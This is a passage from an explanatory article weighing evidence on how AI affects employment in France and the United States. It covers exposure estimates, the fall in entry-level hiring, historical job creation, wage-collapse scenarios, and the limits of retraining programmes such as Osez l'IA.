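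They also count different things. DG Trésor (2026), the English edition of the same note, lists French estimates from the consultancies Roland Berger and McKinsey, the government's AI Commission and the economist Axelle Arquié. Some count every job that AI might affect, while others separate the jobs at risk from those AI would improve.

Arquié's own figures vary greatly depending on whether they measure the share of work or the share of occupations. In a 2026 study for the credit insurer Coface, she and two co-authors estimate that generative AI could already automate 3.8% of the work done in France, and up to 16.3% within two to five years. They also estimate that if AI agents, which carry out sequences of tasks on their own, were widely used, more than 40% of occupations would have at least 30% of their tasks open to automation.

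That last figure and the 16.3% could describe the same labour market, although the last figure sounds much worse. If AI could do 35% of the work in four of ten equally sized occupations and 5% in the other six, it could automate 17% of all work, while 40% of jobs would be in occupations above the 30% threshold. With a 50% threshold, the share of jobs at risk would be zero. None of these figures is a forecast of how many people will lose their jobs.

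A job's exposure to AI also doesn't show whether AI will replace workers or help them. A 2024 study by the French economist Antonin Bergeaud, which Chopard and colleagues use, rates occupations on both exposure and how easily AI could replace workers. Telemarketers are the most exposed and the easiest to replace. Lawyers, architects and doctors are exposed too, but AI is more likely to complement their work. OpenAI's economists make a similar distinction for the United States, where they estimate that 18% of jobs face a high risk of automation, 24% will see their mix of tasks change substantially, 12% will grow thanks to AI and 46% will see less immediate change. OpenAI sells AI and so has an interest in reassuring the public, but the 18% estimate is not reassuring.

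A job's exposure to automation does not necessarily mean that it will disappear. In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne classed 47% of American jobs as exposed to automation within about ten years, but the mass job losses that many people expected did not happen.

### Total employment so far

Researchers usually test whether AI has already reduced employment by comparing occupations or firms that are more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, before and after the release of ChatGPT. If employment in the exposed group starts to lag, some of the gap may be due to AI. Chopard and colleagues conclude that recent studies show no clear effect on total employment. Of the five studies they summarize, three find no effect, one on Europe finds either no effect or a small gain, and one on the United Kingdom finds a loss.

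Results can depend on how exposure to AI is measured. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), economists at the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, tried several measures on US unemployment data. Only two of the measures showed a statistically significant rise in unemployment among exposed workers compared with others, and the rise was small (0.2 to 0.3 percentage points).

One of the two reasons Chopard and colleagues give for the lack of a visible effect is that only about 20% of firms in the European Union used AI in 2025. This is less convincing for France than it looks, because large firms there are the most likely to use AI. But a firm can use AI without using it enough to eliminate any jobs.

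Their other reason is that job losses and job gains offset each other. Firms that adopt AI tend to grow and to create more jobs than they cut. But some of that growth may come from taking business from competitors that do not use AI, so job gains at these firms don't show that total employment has risen.

Companies attributed only 4.5% to 6.2% of the American layoffs announced in 2025 to AI, and some of those may have had other causes, such as excessive hiring after the pandemic. Still, companies in France and the United States have increasingly blamed AI for job cuts since 2025, and 62% of French people see it as a risk to employment. In a Resume Templates survey of 1,000 American business leaders, 59% admitted using AI to explain hiring freezes. Those explanations may have been true, but the admissions make company statements poor evidence of AI's effect on employment.

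Layoff figures would also miss job cuts made by leaving posts unfilled. The evidence on hiring is mixed. LinkedIn's data show no effect of AI on hiring in more or less exposed occupations, and the OECD finds that vacancies in the most exposed sectors have moved much like those in other sectors, except in the United States. But these averages cover workers of all ages, and the clearest signs of trouble are among young workers.

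### Fewer first jobs

Beginners often do routine work that follows explicit rules, which is the kind AI automates most easily. But AI could also help them learn faster and narrow the gap with experienced colleagues. Chopard and colleagues compare five studies. Four find that AI has reduced employment of junior workers, three in the United States and one in the United Kingdom. The fifth finds no effect in Denmark, but its data stop in 2024.

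The best-known study is by Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues. They estimate that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16%, relative to other workers, between November 2022 and July 2025. Junior employment fell where AI automates work but held steady or rose where it mainly assists workers. This makes a general economic slowdown a less likely explanation, since there is no obvious reason it would affect only the jobs that AI automates. *L'IA touche particulièrement les postes de débutants*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, reports a 19% fall from Stanford research on the same age group and attributes it to weaker recruitment rather than mass layoffs.

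In France, employment in computer services fell by 3.0% between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Insee figures in the DG Trésor note. The number of workers under 30 fell by the equivalent of 3.8% of the industry's workforce, while the number of older workers rose slightly. This fits a slowdown in hiring, because if firms stop recruiting young workers to replace those who turn 30, the younger group shrinks and the older one grows even if no one is dismissed.

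The industry is also a check on the argument about demand. Its sales have kept growing, as expected from OpenAI's elasticity for developers, but too slowly to maintain employment, whether or not AI is the cause.

A newer French figure is larger. Le Monde Informatique's *Les entreprises qui n'embauchent plus de jeunes sont mortes* (2026) cites a study by the business school HEC and the Banque de France, which found that hiring of people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts fell by 28.3% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This figure measures new hires, not the total number of young people employed in those occupations. Estimating how much of the fall is due to AI would also require data on the change in less exposed occupations over the same period.

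Unemployment among French people aged 15 to 24 rose from 19.1% to 21.1% in the year to early 2026. This rise is much weaker evidence about AI, since the figure includes young people looking for work in construction, restaurants and other trades where AI is still rare. Young workers are more likely to be on temporary contracts, and they lose work first when the economy weakens. Less generous apprenticeship support may also have contributed.

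Even so, the evidence on beginners is strong enough to take seriously, and it supports the claim that some kinds of job are shrinking, at least at entry level. Firms that hire no juniors will also eventually run out of experienced staff, a problem that total employment figures would not show for years. Éric Boisson, head of the digital consultancy Zol, told Le Monde Informatique that such firms would be dead in 10 or 15 years. Each firm may still be tempted to let others train juniors and then recruit them.

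### Will new work appear again?

Past innovations created more jobs than they destroyed, according to a review of four decades of research cited by Chopard and colleagues. They also cite work by the American economist David Autor and colleagues showing that 60% of workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Electricity and the internet changed the work people did without reducing the number employed. Over time, people also took some of the productivity gains as shorter working hours.

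All this depended on people being better than machines at whatever work came next. When tractors replaced farm labourers, factories and offices needed people, because a tractor could not assemble a car or keep accounts. If AI can learn the new tasks as quickly as people can, higher demand will create work, but machines may do most of it. Chopard and colleagues accept that AI could replace skilled workers on a large scale if AI agents and AI-equipped robots become widespread. Programmers already use agents heavily, so part of that scenario is under way.

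A member of parliament raised a related objection in a written question published by the Assemblée nationale. Philippe Aghion has argued, citing a study of French firms, that adopting AI increases employment. The deputy points out that the study's data run from 2014 to 2020, before generative AI, so we cannot infer from them what a far more capable system would do. This criticism is fair because the firms were using narrower tools, and Chopard and colleagues note that the favourable effects came especially from uses such as computer security and improving production processes.

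The same question cites the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who model a scenario in which rapid automation drives the competitive wage towards zero. If a machine can do everything a worker can, no employer has to pay the worker more than the machine costs. People might still find jobs, but at wages they could not live on, so the number of jobs would no longer be a good measure of how workers were doing. The result holds only if automation reaches nearly all work. While people are still needed for some essential tasks, cheaper machines can make their labour more valuable.

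Jobs could also be lost in less extreme circumstances. In *Un éminent économiste met en garde que l'IA pourrait tripler le chômage*, another Developpez.com article, Acemoglu warns that American unemployment could triple within ten years in the worst case, if the country does not change course. This is compatible with his view that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over a decade, because a tool that replaces workers while saving little money would bring job losses without the lower prices and extra demand that normally create new jobs.

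By contrast, Verdugo (2025), in *L'IA et l'emploi*, considers industrialised countries more likely to face recruitment difficulties than the end of work, because birth rates have fallen. A shrinking workforce would make some job losses easier to absorb, but a shortage of nurses in Brest would be little help to a 50-year-old telemarketer in Lyon with no medical training.

Bouzou does not appear to have replied to any of these objections. The historical record is a good reason to doubt predictions of mass unemployment in the next few years, particularly since total employment shows no clear effect from AI so far. It is a much weaker guide to what would happen if AI could also do most new tasks.

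### Retraining and its limits

Even if new jobs fully replace the old ones, the people who lose their jobs may not be the ones who get the new ones. At a hearing on AI and employment on 8 April, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 62* (2026), the social affairs committee heard that job losses were certain and that the transitions would be very costly. The hearing included Arquié, Simon Bunel of the Banque de France and Laure Baquero, who works on forecasts at Unédic and wrote its review. Total employment could still hold steady, since a country can lose and create a million jobs in the same year.

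In simulations for the Conseil d'analyse économique, which advises the French prime minister, Léonard Bocquet finds that delays in moving workers to new jobs would eliminate 40% of the economic benefit of adopting robots on a large scale. The loss could be smaller with AI if, as Chopard and colleagues suggest, the skilled workers it affects have more skills they can use in other jobs, but it could be larger if AI spreads faster than robots did.

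The government's main programme, *Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI"), aims to train 15 million people by 2030, about half of all French workers. Courses on using AI should help employers and workers whose tasks are changing. They will do less for a telemarketer who needs to learn a different job because telemarketing is disappearing, or for a graduate who knows how to use the tools but can't find a first job. Chopard and colleagues therefore want the state to identify the workers who would find it hardest to retrain, and to help people move between occupations.
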